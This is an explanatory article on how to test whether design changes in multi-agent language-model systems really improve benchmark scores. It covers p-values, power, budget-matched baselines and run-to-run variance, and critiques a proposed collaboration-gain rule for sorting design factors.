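# Statistical significance testing for design factors in multi-agent benchmarks

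## What does it mean to call a design factor positive or negative?

For AI systems in which several language models work together, statistical significance testing is a way to judge whether a design change affected performance or the scores differed only by chance.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and choosing each next step based on the results. A multi-agent system has several of these agents work on one task and lets them exchange messages or divide the work. SciAgents, an example in the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), produces scientific hypotheses using separate agents in the roles of "Ontologist", "Scientist" and "Critic".

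A design factor is a feature of a multi-agent system that its builder can change, such as the number of agents, the role each one plays or which agents can write to which. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, complain that builders mostly choose among factors by blind trial and error. Builders change something, run the old and new versions on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and keep the change if the score went up. But the same system rarely gets the same score twice. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the problem, traces the variation to hardware, the agent's environment, the grading and the random sampling of a model's words.

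### A reviewer joins the system

Suppose a builder has one agent that repairs software bugs and a benchmark of 100 bugs. Each bug is a task, and the agent succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The builder then adds a second agent, a reviewer, which reads every proposed repair and can send it back with comments. The reviewer is the design factor, and the first agent working alone is the baseline against which the builder judges it.

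An episode is one attempt by one system at one bug, and a run is one pass over all 100 bugs. The builder does five runs with each system, which gives 500 episodes per system. The baseline succeeds in 300 episodes (60%), and the system with the reviewer succeeds in 320 (64%).

Those averages might come from five baseline runs scoring 56, 64, 60, 57 and 63%, and five runs with the reviewer scoring 67, 60, 65, 61 and 67%. A builder who compared only the first run of each system would have seen a gain of 11 points, while one who compared only the second runs would have seen a drop of 4 points.

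Both systems work within the same token budget. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and that providers charge for.) Without this condition the comparison would mean little, because a reviewer adds model calls, and extra calls can also help a single agent think for longer or produce several answers and take a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single "greedy" pass, in which the model produces one answer by always taking the most likely next token. In 53 of these, the advantage vanished or reversed against a baseline that drew several samples.

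One of the audited studies tested debate, in which agents read and criticize one another's answers, on 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single attempt averaged 67.0%, debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five independent answers 74.7%. Debate therefore looks like a gain of 4.5 points if the baseline is a single attempt, but a loss of 3.2 points if it is the majority vote. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, with equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require chaining several facts together.

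In the invented case, the baseline could use the reviewer's share of tokens for more work of its own, so a bigger budget cannot explain the four-point difference. The difference could still be due to chance.

### Which effect does the builder want to know?

The four points are an observed difference. The builder wants something the benchmark does not display directly, namely how much the reviewer changes the chance of success. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by splitting each score into a mean, which the system would approach if it attempted the same task over and over, and a random part that averages out to zero. For a pass-or-fail task, the mean is simply the probability of success. Write bᵢ for the baseline's probability of repairing bug i, and rᵢ for the probability once the reviewer is there. The reviewer's effect on that bug is rᵢ − bᵢ, and there are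 two sensible ways to average it:

- Effect on these tasks: the mean of rᵢ − bᵢ over the 100 bugs in the benchmark.
- Effect on tasks like them: the mean of r − b over the whole population of bugs from which these 100 came.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for single systems, between performance on the fixed benchmark ("benchmark accuracy") and performance on all potential items similar to those in it ("generalized accuracy").

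The choice changes how sure the builder can be. Suppose the reviewer is good at catching faulty loops and bad at judging configuration files, and the benchmark happens to be full of faulty loops. The gain on these 100 bugs is real, and enough runs would measure it to any desired precision, but no number of runs would show that the next 100 bugs contain fewer loops. Uncertainty about the wider effect includes the chance involved in which tasks were in the benchmark, and only more tasks reduce that. *New Report*, in which the US standards institute NIST announced the work of Keller and colleagues, notes that, as a result, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

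A builder whose product has to handle exactly these 100 bugs needs to know a factor's effect on these tasks. Most labels, such as "reviewers help", are broader statements about future work, and so about the effect on tasks like these. Miller describes this wider population of tasks as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and the benchmark is not a random sample from it. Below, "effect" still means the effect on tasks like these, though.

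### From a difference to a p-value

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. It depends on the number of tasks and runs and on how much results vary. If the standard error of the reviewer's estimated effect were 3 points, for example, an estimate of 4 points could easily come from a true effect of 1 or 7.

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that the effect is zero. Here, the null hypothesis is that adding the reviewer does not change the average chance of repairing a bug.

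The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation hold. The observed gain is about 1.33 standard errors from zero. If the reviewer had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time, so p = 0.18.

The significance level is a cut-off for the p-value, by convention 0.05, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data and then compares with the p-value calculated from the data. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns against confusing the two. The reviewer's gain has a p-value of 0.18, which is above 0.05, so it is not statistically significant.

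A test with a cut-off can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result where there is no effect. If the reviewer had no effect and the builder repeated the whole experiment many times, 5% of the repetitions would still be significant, half of them as gains and half as losses. A false negative is a non-significant result where there is an effect. The builder has just obtained one if the reviewer does add four points.

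Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. With a standard error of 3 points and a true gain of 4 points, the builder's experiment has a power of about 27%, so it would miss the gain about 73% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. For the reviewer, it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about −2 to +10 points. The interval contains every effect size that a test at the 5% level would not reject, which makes it much more informative than "not significant" alone.

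### What a p-value is not

The 0.18 measures how surprising the data would be if the reviewer were useless. Because the calculation is based on that assumption, 0.18 can't be the probability that the reviewer is useless, or that chance alone produced the gain.

A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect, as Wasserstein and Lazar state in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance. If the builder had used many more bugs and reduced the standard error to 1 point, the same four-point gain would have had a p-value below 0.001, even though the reviewer would be no better.

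The most damaging mistake in labeling design factors is to treat a large p-value as evidence of no effect. Greenland and colleagues point out that many other hypotheses fit the same data at least as well. In the example, the observed gain of 4 points is as far from 8 as it is from 0, so a test of "the reviewer adds exactly 8 points" would also give p = 0.18. The result is therefore no better evidence for a useless reviewer than for an excellent one that adds 8 points.

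The definition of a p-value also requires "every other assumption" to be correct. If the builder had written ten versions of the reviewer's instructions and reported only the best, the p-value would no longer fit that definition, even if it was calculated correctly.

Training gives limited protection against these errors. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

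### Four states of affairs and two labels

Before running anything, the builder can choose a smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would change the decision. It might be 2 points, because a reviewer makes the system slower and harder to maintain, and a smaller gain would not be worth that. Four outcomes are then possible. The last column of the table applies the simplest two-way rule, which is close to the one Fan and colleagues propose. It labels the factor "positive" if the system with the factor does significantly better than the baseline, and "negative" otherwise.

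| State of affairs | An interval that would show it, in points | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer helps | +3 to +9 | Positive |
| The reviewer harms | −9 to −3 | Negative |
| The reviewer makes no difference that matters | −1 to +1.5 | Negative |
| Undetermined | −2 to +10 | Negative |

Whether the reviewer helps, harms or makes no difference that matters is a fact about the reviewer, while "undetermined" describes the experiment: the interval is wide enough to include a small loss, no effect and a large gain, and more data would narrow it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, make this the central distinction in reading a non-significant result, which can come from an effect too small to matter or from too few and too noisy measurements. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, also treats "undetermined" as a separate outcome, and allows for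 one more case, in which an effect is distinguishable from zero but too small to matter. For example, an interval of +0.5 to +1.5 would make the reviewer "positive", but the gain would be too small to be useful to the builder.

Real experiments produce the same mixture. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single customer-service agent with a team of three, in which one agent plans and talks to the customer, one handles the database and one advises on company policy. Each comparison covered 50 tasks, and each system attempted every task three times. With OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano, the team scored 2.7 points higher than the single agent on airline tasks, with an interval from −6.7 to +12.7, and 13.3 points lower on telecom tasks, with an interval from −20.7 to −6.0. The two-way rule calls both results "negative", although the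 telecom result is good evidence of harm and the airline result is compatible with a substantial benefit.

Builders have to decide whether to include a component, as a defender of the rule can point out, and Wasserstein and Lazar grant that practical work often demands a yes or a no. A builder can leave the reviewer out of a product for now because nobody has shown that it helps. But an interval from −2 to +10 does not support the general claim that reviewers are a negative factor, which other builders may act on.

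Builders will use the label to decide which components to keep. Fan and colleagues call the negative set "a critical pruning signal" that should spare builders from tuning useless designs. This is a sound motive because agents are expensive. In the comparisons by Yang and Shi, the multi-agent team typically wrote between 2.8 and 6.1 times as many tokens per conversation as the single agent. In 2025 figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic put multi-agent systems at about 15 times the tokens of an ordinary chat. A false positive leads a builder to pay for extra tokens that bring no benefit. A false negative is less expensive at first but harder to notice later, because a builder who has cut a component seldom has a reason to test it again.

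## How does the collaboration gain rule sort factors?

Fan and colleagues set out their two-way rule in February 2026, in a position paper that argues for a method and tries it on a few small cases. The rule rests on a ratio that they call collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the performance of the multi-agent system, measured on whatever scale suits the task. Φ_S is the best result a single agent can achieve with the same total resources. If the two are equal, Γ is 1 and collaboration has added nothing. For the reviewer in the running example, Γ is 64/60, or about 1.07. Fan and colleagues chose a ratio for its simplicity and allow other ways of comparing the two scores.

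Γ is meant to distinguish the effect of collaboration from the effect of using more tokens. If five agents beat one agent only because they use five times the tokens, a single agent given the same total should do as well, and Γ should be no higher than 1.

### What the single agent is allowed to do

"Best result" needs a definition, and Fan and colleagues give three, depending on what the task produces:

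- Accumulative tasks, such as tracking many targets: several single agents share the budget and work without contact, and the baseline is the sum of what they achieve.
- Coverage tasks, such as a set of mathematics problems: a single agent makes as many independent attempts as the budget allows, and the baseline counts every problem that at least one attempt solves.
- Single-solution tasks, such as writing a program or a plan: one agent spends the whole budget on one answer, by reasoning at greater length or reflecting on its own work.

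Two matching conditions apply to all three. The single agent must use the team's most capable model, so that a gain from giving one member a better model is not mistaken for a gain from collaboration. It must also use as much of the task's limiting resource (such as tokens, samples or tool calls) as the team does.

These conditions are strict because any single-agent baseline tested is only a lower bound on the best that a single agent could do, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out. Noise aside, a measured Γ is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. A team has shown no gain if it loses to a single agent with no more resources, and even if it wins, a better single-agent strategy may still beat it.

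The coverage baseline can err the other way. Suppose the 100 tasks in the running example were mathematics problems, the single agent still scored 60% and the two-agent system 64%, and the two-agent system's budget allowed the single agent two attempts. If every problem had a 60% chance of success per attempt, at least one of the two attempts would succeed on 84% of problems, and Γ would be 64/84, or 0.76. If half the problems had a 90% chance and half a 30% chance, coverage would be 75% and Γ would be 0.85. If the agent always solved the same 60 problems and never the other 40, a second attempt would add nothing and Γ would stay at 1.07.

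A more basic objection is that the baseline gets credit if any of its attempts is correct, while the team has to submit one answer. A real single agent could only match this coverage score if it had some way to recognize the correct attempt, such as a proof checker. Where a checker exists, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi would give it to both systems. Fan and colleagues also name self-consistency as an example of the sampling they have in mind, but self-consistency returns a single answer, chosen by majority vote over the attempts. A vote can never score higher than coverage, because the winning answer has to be among the attempts, but it can score lower. The two readings can therefore put the same factor in different classes.

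Whether debate appears to help can depend on whether the baseline is one attempt or the best of three. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MASTraceBench*, recorded the first proposal of each of three agents and checked whether the team's final answer improved on the best of them. On a task in which agents assemble a chain of evidence, debate beat the best first proposal in 4.4% of cases and fell below it in 39.8%. Yet the debating team scored 77.9 on this task, against 74.0 for a single agent, and also beat the single agent on the other five tasks. Li and colleagues also use the name "Collaboration Gain", but for a plain difference in scores with unequal token use, so their figures are not values of Γ. Unless a checker is available, a majority vote seems the fairer baseline for coverage tasks.

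### Two classes for every outcome

Fan and colleagues define the classes as follows:

- Class I, the positive factors, are those "yielding Γ > 1 with statistical significance".
- Class II, the negative factors, are those that "fail to significantly outperform the baseline", which they write as Γ ≲ 1.

Every factor without a significant gain falls into Class II, whether it does harm, has no effect or was tested on too little data to tell. The reviewer, with a Γ of 1.07 and a p-value of 0.18, is in Class II, but the same success rates on four times as many bugs would put it in Class I.

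This matters most for small gains, and gains at equal budgets can be small. *PACE* found mostly losses against sampled or budget-matched baselines, but *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports gains at comparable compute. Debate scored 1.3 points above self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents, in which layers of models build on one another's answers, scored 2.7 points above it. These gains correspond to Γ of about 1.02 and 1.04. Whether a factor with a Γ of 1.02 falls in Class I or Class II depends largely on how many tasks the experimenter runs.

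Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for a Class II result. Either the agents merely repeat what one agent would have done, or they interfere with one another, for example through coordination overhead. Both explanations concern the design, and neither covers a shortage of data, which may be the most common reason. Among 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted 35 in which the multi-agent system was ahead by more than 1.96 standard errors, 171 in which it was behind by more than that, and 268 in which it was neither. (The count assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results on the same question.) Under the rule of Fan and colleagues, 439 of the 474 would be negative, but for 61% of those the data would not show harm. The eight studies behind these comparisons are not a random sample of the literature, so the exact share may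 not carry over.

The rule also appears in looser forms elsewhere in the proposal. In the introduction, Fan and colleagues propose checking whether changing a factor improves performance, then confirming the factor "if and only if Γ > 1". This version does not mention significance, and the reviewer would pass it. Later they add a "stability filtering stage" to guard against random noise. This stage promotes a factor if it keeps up a "sustained" advantage. Neither the main text nor the appendices specify a test, a number of runs or a margin by which Γ must exceed 1, so two teams following the proposal could sort factors differently from the same data.

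Asking for a sustained advantage is sensible, though, because even a significant result can disappear. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, compared ways of passing on warnings about earlier failures. The systems should perform alike on the first attempt at a task, when there are no warnings to pass on. But two of them differed by 18 points on that attempt over 100 tasks (p = 0.012 after correction for multiple comparisons). When the comparison was repeated with a second random seed, the difference was −3 points.

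### What the demonstrations can support

Fan and colleagues' first demonstration of Γ, in an appendix, compares two topologies (patterns of who passes work to whom). In the chain, five agents work one after another. In the tree, the work branches after the third agent. All agents use the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the baseline is a single agent that reasons at length within the same token budget. Fan and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each of three datasets, which cover writing software, proposing research ideas and composing sentences from given words. Γ was modestly above 1 for the chain and below 1 for the tree.

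This design is reasonable because only the topology differs between the two teams, but 30 tasks is a small sample. If the scores were pass-or-fail with a success rate near 60%, and each system made one independent attempt per task, the standard error of a difference would be about 13 points. A gain would have to be around 25 points, or a Γ of about 1.4, to be significant. Graded scores and a task-by-task comparison would probably reduce the gain needed, but "modest" gains could still be noise, and Fan and colleagues give no interval or test that would show whether they are.

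The second demonstration compares three versions of a team with a budget of 20,000 tokens on one task, a navigation program called "Navigation Buddy". The quality score is the product of completeness, executability (whether the program runs) and consistency with the requirements. Executability was 1 for every system, so the differences in quality come from completeness and consistency.

| System | Completeness | Consistency | Quality | Γ |
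|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Phase 1: CEO, CTO and programmer | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| Phase 2: a coding model for the programmer | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Phase 3: five agents, with programmers in sequence | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Fan and colleagues report one set of scores per system, with no interval, significance test or repeated run. If the single agent's program had scored 0.45 for completeness instead of 0.35, its quality would have been 0.34 and the first team's Γ would have been 1.00. The table does not show whether the same agent would have produced such a program on a second attempt. Even if the scores were perfectly repeatable, they would describe only one navigation program.

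The baseline in the second phase is also a problem. The programmer switched from the general Qwen3 model to the coding model Qwen3-Coder, but the single agent's score stayed at 0.27. Fan and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that all the models have about 30 billion parameters. However, their own matching condition requires the single agent to use the team's most capable model, which on a programming task is presumably Qwen3-Coder. Part of the jump to 1.85 may therefore come from the better model alone.

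The logs give some reason to think that the differences are more than noise. The single agent lost track of its plan and left placeholders in the code as its context filled up. This fits the prediction in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that teams become competitive when a single agent uses a long context poorly. In the third phase, the second programmer received a project of many files and reduced it to a single script. These are plausible mechanisms that a proper experiment should look for.

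Fan and colleagues call the work an "exploratory pre-experiment" and limit their conclusions to the settings they tried. As exploratory work, the demonstrations succeed because they show that one can calculate Γ for a real system and that it changes when the design changes. But the demonstrations do not place any factor in Class I, because that requires statistical significance.

### Does Γ measure the factor or the whole system?

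Γ compares a whole team with a single agent. Moving from one agent to the first Navigation Buddy team changed the number of agents, introduced messages between them and gave each a different role. Fan and colleagues present this phase as a probe of role diversity, but the value of 1.26 reflects all three changes combined. To isolate the effect of roles, they would have needed a team of three agents without specialized roles.

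*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind by changing only the agents' roles in DyLAN, a system that scores its agents by how much they contribute. The system answered 53.40% of questions correctly with task-specific experts and 54.41% with generic assistants. This result does not support the idea that expertise was responsible for the system's performance, though a one-point difference does not prove that generic roles are better.

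The second phase of Navigation Buddy allows a comparison with and without the factor. Quality was 0.50 with the coding model and 0.34 without it, a gain of 0.16, or a ratio of 1.47. This calculation does not use the single agent's score, so the doubts about that baseline do not affect it, but the doubts about running each system once still apply.

A factor can harm a system whose Γ stays above 1, or help one whose Γ stays below 1. Suppose adding a fact-checker lowers one team's Γ from 1.30 to 1.20, while introducing a fixed message format raises another's from 0.70 to 0.90. The second team is still worse than a single agent. A builder who checks only whether Γ is above 1 would count the fact-checker as positive and the format as negative. The two-step version of the rule would reject the fact-checker, because its first step requires an improvement, but it would also reject the format. Rejecting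 the format is reasonable when deciding whether to use a team at all, but not when judging the format itself, which a better team could also use.

In the running example, the two questions are the same because removing the reviewer leaves a single agent. In a larger team they differ, and "without the factor" can mean several things. A builder could delete the reviewer or replace it with either an agent that approves everything or a second general-purpose agent. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such choices affect how much credit an agent receives. Deleting agents, for instance, identifies a system's structural bottlenecks.

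It is also worth checking that the factor was active. For example, a reviewer agent that approves every repair without comment is part of the design but contributes nothing to the result. *OpenCollab* (2026), which presents a platform for building teams of coding agents, tracks whether the configured collaboration takes place. It finds large differences between configurations and concludes that an evaluation without this check cannot attribute gains to collaboration.

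### Why filter before measuring?

Fan and colleagues want to sort factors into the two classes before any quantitative modeling. There are many possible factors, and they argue that a regression (a statistical model that estimates the effects of several factors together) would be noisy if it included unverified ones. So they would first discard the factors that do not work, then study and tune the rest.

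Some filtering is unavoidable when each experiment is expensive, but data too noisy to estimate a factor's effect are also too noisy to sort the factor reliably. A regression would at least give a small estimated effect with a wide interval, whereas the filter labels the factor "negative" and drops it from later study.

Fan and colleagues answer three objections to their approach. The first is that testing many factors against strict baselines takes a lot of work, and accuracy is easier to track. They reply that accuracy alone cannot show whether a gain came from the design or from a bigger budget. That is a good argument for matched baselines, but significance and stability also require more tasks and repeated runs, and the proposal does not estimate how many.

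The second objection, from systems theory, is that taking a system apart loses the behavior that emerges from the whole. Fan and colleagues compare their method to genetics, where studying individual genes helps explain complex organisms. The analogy is fair, but geneticists also study how genes interact, and a filter that tests one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors.

In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five agents with private calendars to agree on a meeting time, and added features to the team in stages. With GPT-5-nano, the success rate was 1% for free conversation, 2% when the agents also kept a structured memory of their negotiations, and 42% when they had both the memory and a protocol that divided the conversation into phases. Almost any filter would have rejected memory on its own. It is unknown whether the later gain depended on memory, because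 Chu and colleagues did not test the protocol without it, and a builder who had already discarded memory could not find out either.

The third objection is that the method finds correlations, not causes. Fan and colleagues reply that sorting factors lays the foundation for later causal models, although elsewhere they describe a factor that passes as a "verified causal driver". A stronger answer is that a builder who switches a factor on and off while keeping everything else the same is running an experiment, so a difference beyond chance is evidence of a causal effect in that setting. This defense works for the comparison with and without the factor, but not for Γ when the team and the single agent differ in several ways at once.

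Later work on the same problem has used other measures. *MASBench* shares authors with the proposal of Fan and colleagues, but it reports task scores, the tokens spent on messages and the ratio between them, not Γ. *PACE* is closer to Γ because it also tests whether a team beats a single agent with equal resources, but it gives one of three verdicts. A team shows a gain if it beats a baseline with at least as many resources, and a gain is ruled out if a baseline with no more resources does as well or better. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. Of 516 configurations, 51 showed a gain, 356 were ruled out and 109 were undetermined.

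The third verdict in *PACE*, undetermined, means that the baseline had too few resources for a fair comparison, whereas the uncertainty in the reviewer example came from having too few tasks. *PACE* bases its verdicts on which score is higher, without a significance test, so a team that scores one point below the baseline by chance counts as "ruled out".

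## How much do scores change between identical runs?

Scores can differ by a point or more between runs even when no design change affects them. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a team of agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One agent, the Diagnostician, produces the ranking, and other agents then check and explain it. The developers reran the team on 624 patients, leaving out one of the later agents each time. Those agents cannot change the ranking, so removing one has no true effect on the score. But the share of patients whose correct disease ranked first still shifted by 1 to 2.5 points, because each rerun queried the Diagnostician afresh.

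In one of these comparisons, the result changed for 57 patients, but the gains and losses mostly canceled out. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the typical net change would be about √57, or 7.5 patients, which is 1.2 points. A builder who did not know that the later agents had no influence on the ranking could easily have mistaken a shift of that size for an effect.

### Where the variation comes from

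A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model draw unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token.

Even at temperature 0, identical runs can produce different outputs. Computers round the numbers they add, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the hardware and with how many requests a server processes at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) adds that model providers may also cause variation by routing requests to different machines or storing the model's numbers at lower precision, neither of which customers can control.

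Variation also depends on the model. Across three runs of that paper's data-processing system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2.

An agent's environment also varies between runs. A command may time out in one run but not another, and a website may be in a different state. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, warns that a single success rate reflects both the agent's ability and the states it happened to encounter. Designs that make more model calls have more chances to encounter a bad state.

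Some benchmarks use another language model to play a user, and its messages also vary between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with images, a human annotator read 100 conversations and found that the simulated user had behaved implausibly in 10. An agent can therefore fail a task because of the simulated user's behavior.

Finally, a language model often grades the result. To measure how much this judge contributes to the variation between runs, Ma and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark three times with two models, then had the judge grade one fixed set of conversations three times. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate, which is how far a run's score typically falls from the average over runs.

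| Model | Everything repeated | Only the judge repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

Variances (squared standard deviations) add when their sources are independent. For GPT-5.4, the agent, user and environment together would therefore contribute a standard deviation of √(1.21² − 0.95²), or about 0.75 points. The same subtraction for Kimi gives an impossible negative variance, probably because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it. These results show that the judge adds noise of around a point, but not whether it adds more than the agent does.

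*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which rates models on building web pages, found that the larger source of variation in ratings depended on the model. For Claude Opus 4.7, ratings varied more when the model rebuilt the pages (a standard deviation of 10.4 rating points) than when the judge regraded the same page (8.5). For another model, regrading caused more variation, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

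### How a small difference grows

Each token an agent writes depends on everything it has written so far, so a single different token changes the probabilities of all later ones, and eventually the commands the agent runs and the results it sees.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared trajectories (complete records of episodes) token by token to find where repeated attempts at the same task diverge. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, two attempts typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature 0, they typically diverged at the 56th, which is still very early in a trajectory that can run to thousands of tokens.

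In one of their examples, the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied more of the code and solved the task.

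A trivial difference can lead to opposite results, as the example shows, but it usually does not. Nearly all pairs of attempts diverge, but many tasks are so easy or so hard for a system that it always succeeds or always fails. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect variation to increase as tasks get longer, because differences have more time to build up. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing short and long tasks.

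### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether a repair works. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass its commands to the computer). They tested each combination at its usual temperature and at temperature 0, and ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times. This produced 60,000 trajectories containing 25.6 billion tokens. All twelve configurations were single-agent systems.

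The table shows the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs, in points.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
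| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A builder who runs a system only once can't tell where in that range the score falls. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be just noise.

The standard deviation at temperature 0 was higher in four of the six pairs and lower in none. The increases could be due to chance, because even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation (the 95% interval extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate). But there is no sign that temperature 0 makes scores more stable. It can also change how well the system performs. For example, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. A builder who plans to use a higher temperature in the product should therefore test at that temperature.

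Results on individual tasks also vary a lot between runs, which the totals don't show. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome would differ between attempts on 37.4% of tasks.

### How many runs does a small gain need?

Bjarnason and colleagues used these standard deviations to calculate how many runs a builder needs to detect an improvement. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, δ the true gain and n the number of runs of each system. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

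At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below the cut-off half the time, so power would be only 50%. For a power of 80%, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. This gives δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), or:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. Halving the gain to 1 point makes n four times as large, or 35.3, which rounds up to 36. The same formula gives the rest of the table. The three standard deviations are the lowest, median and highest of the twelve configurations.

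| True gain | Runs per system if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 1.5 | If σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest entries are too low because the formula assumes that the builder already knows σ. A builder cannot estimate σ from one run of each system, and can estimate it only very poorly from two or three. The error is minor when the formula gives nine runs, since a test that allows for the uncertainty in σ would need about ten.

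More importantly, σ measures variation between repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so the table applies only to the effect on those tasks. Nine runs may not be enough to detect a two-point effect on other, similar tasks.

The table also doesn't apply directly to a smaller benchmark, because a score averaged over fewer tasks varies more from run to run. If 100 tasks were each as unpredictable as these 500, σ would be √5 times as large, or about 3.4 points. Detecting a two-point gain would then take 45 runs per system instead of 9, which is about 4,500 episodes per system in both cases.

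### One task or many

Averaging over many tasks hides most of the variation between runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the same agent's result on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, while agents' total scores varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. Even so, the leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in its three rounds.

This averaging does not help a team that wants an agent for one particular job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents had never seen, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agents, each with two models, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

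The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. If a builder compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one would come out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Almost none of this variation comes from scoring, since retraining the same finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002.

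A factor can have a well-established effect that is hard to see in single runs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched to a larger model, the AUC rose by 0.0091 on average, which was 7.1 standard errors from zero. Yet if each model were run once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

The benchmark in *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) has 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 cases. The same agent ran each case five times. It passed the automated checks every time in 15 cases, failed every time in one, and had mixed results in the other 16. The overall quality index looked much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But the automated checks are just one of six measures averaged in the index, so a stable index doesn't guarantee a stable success rate.

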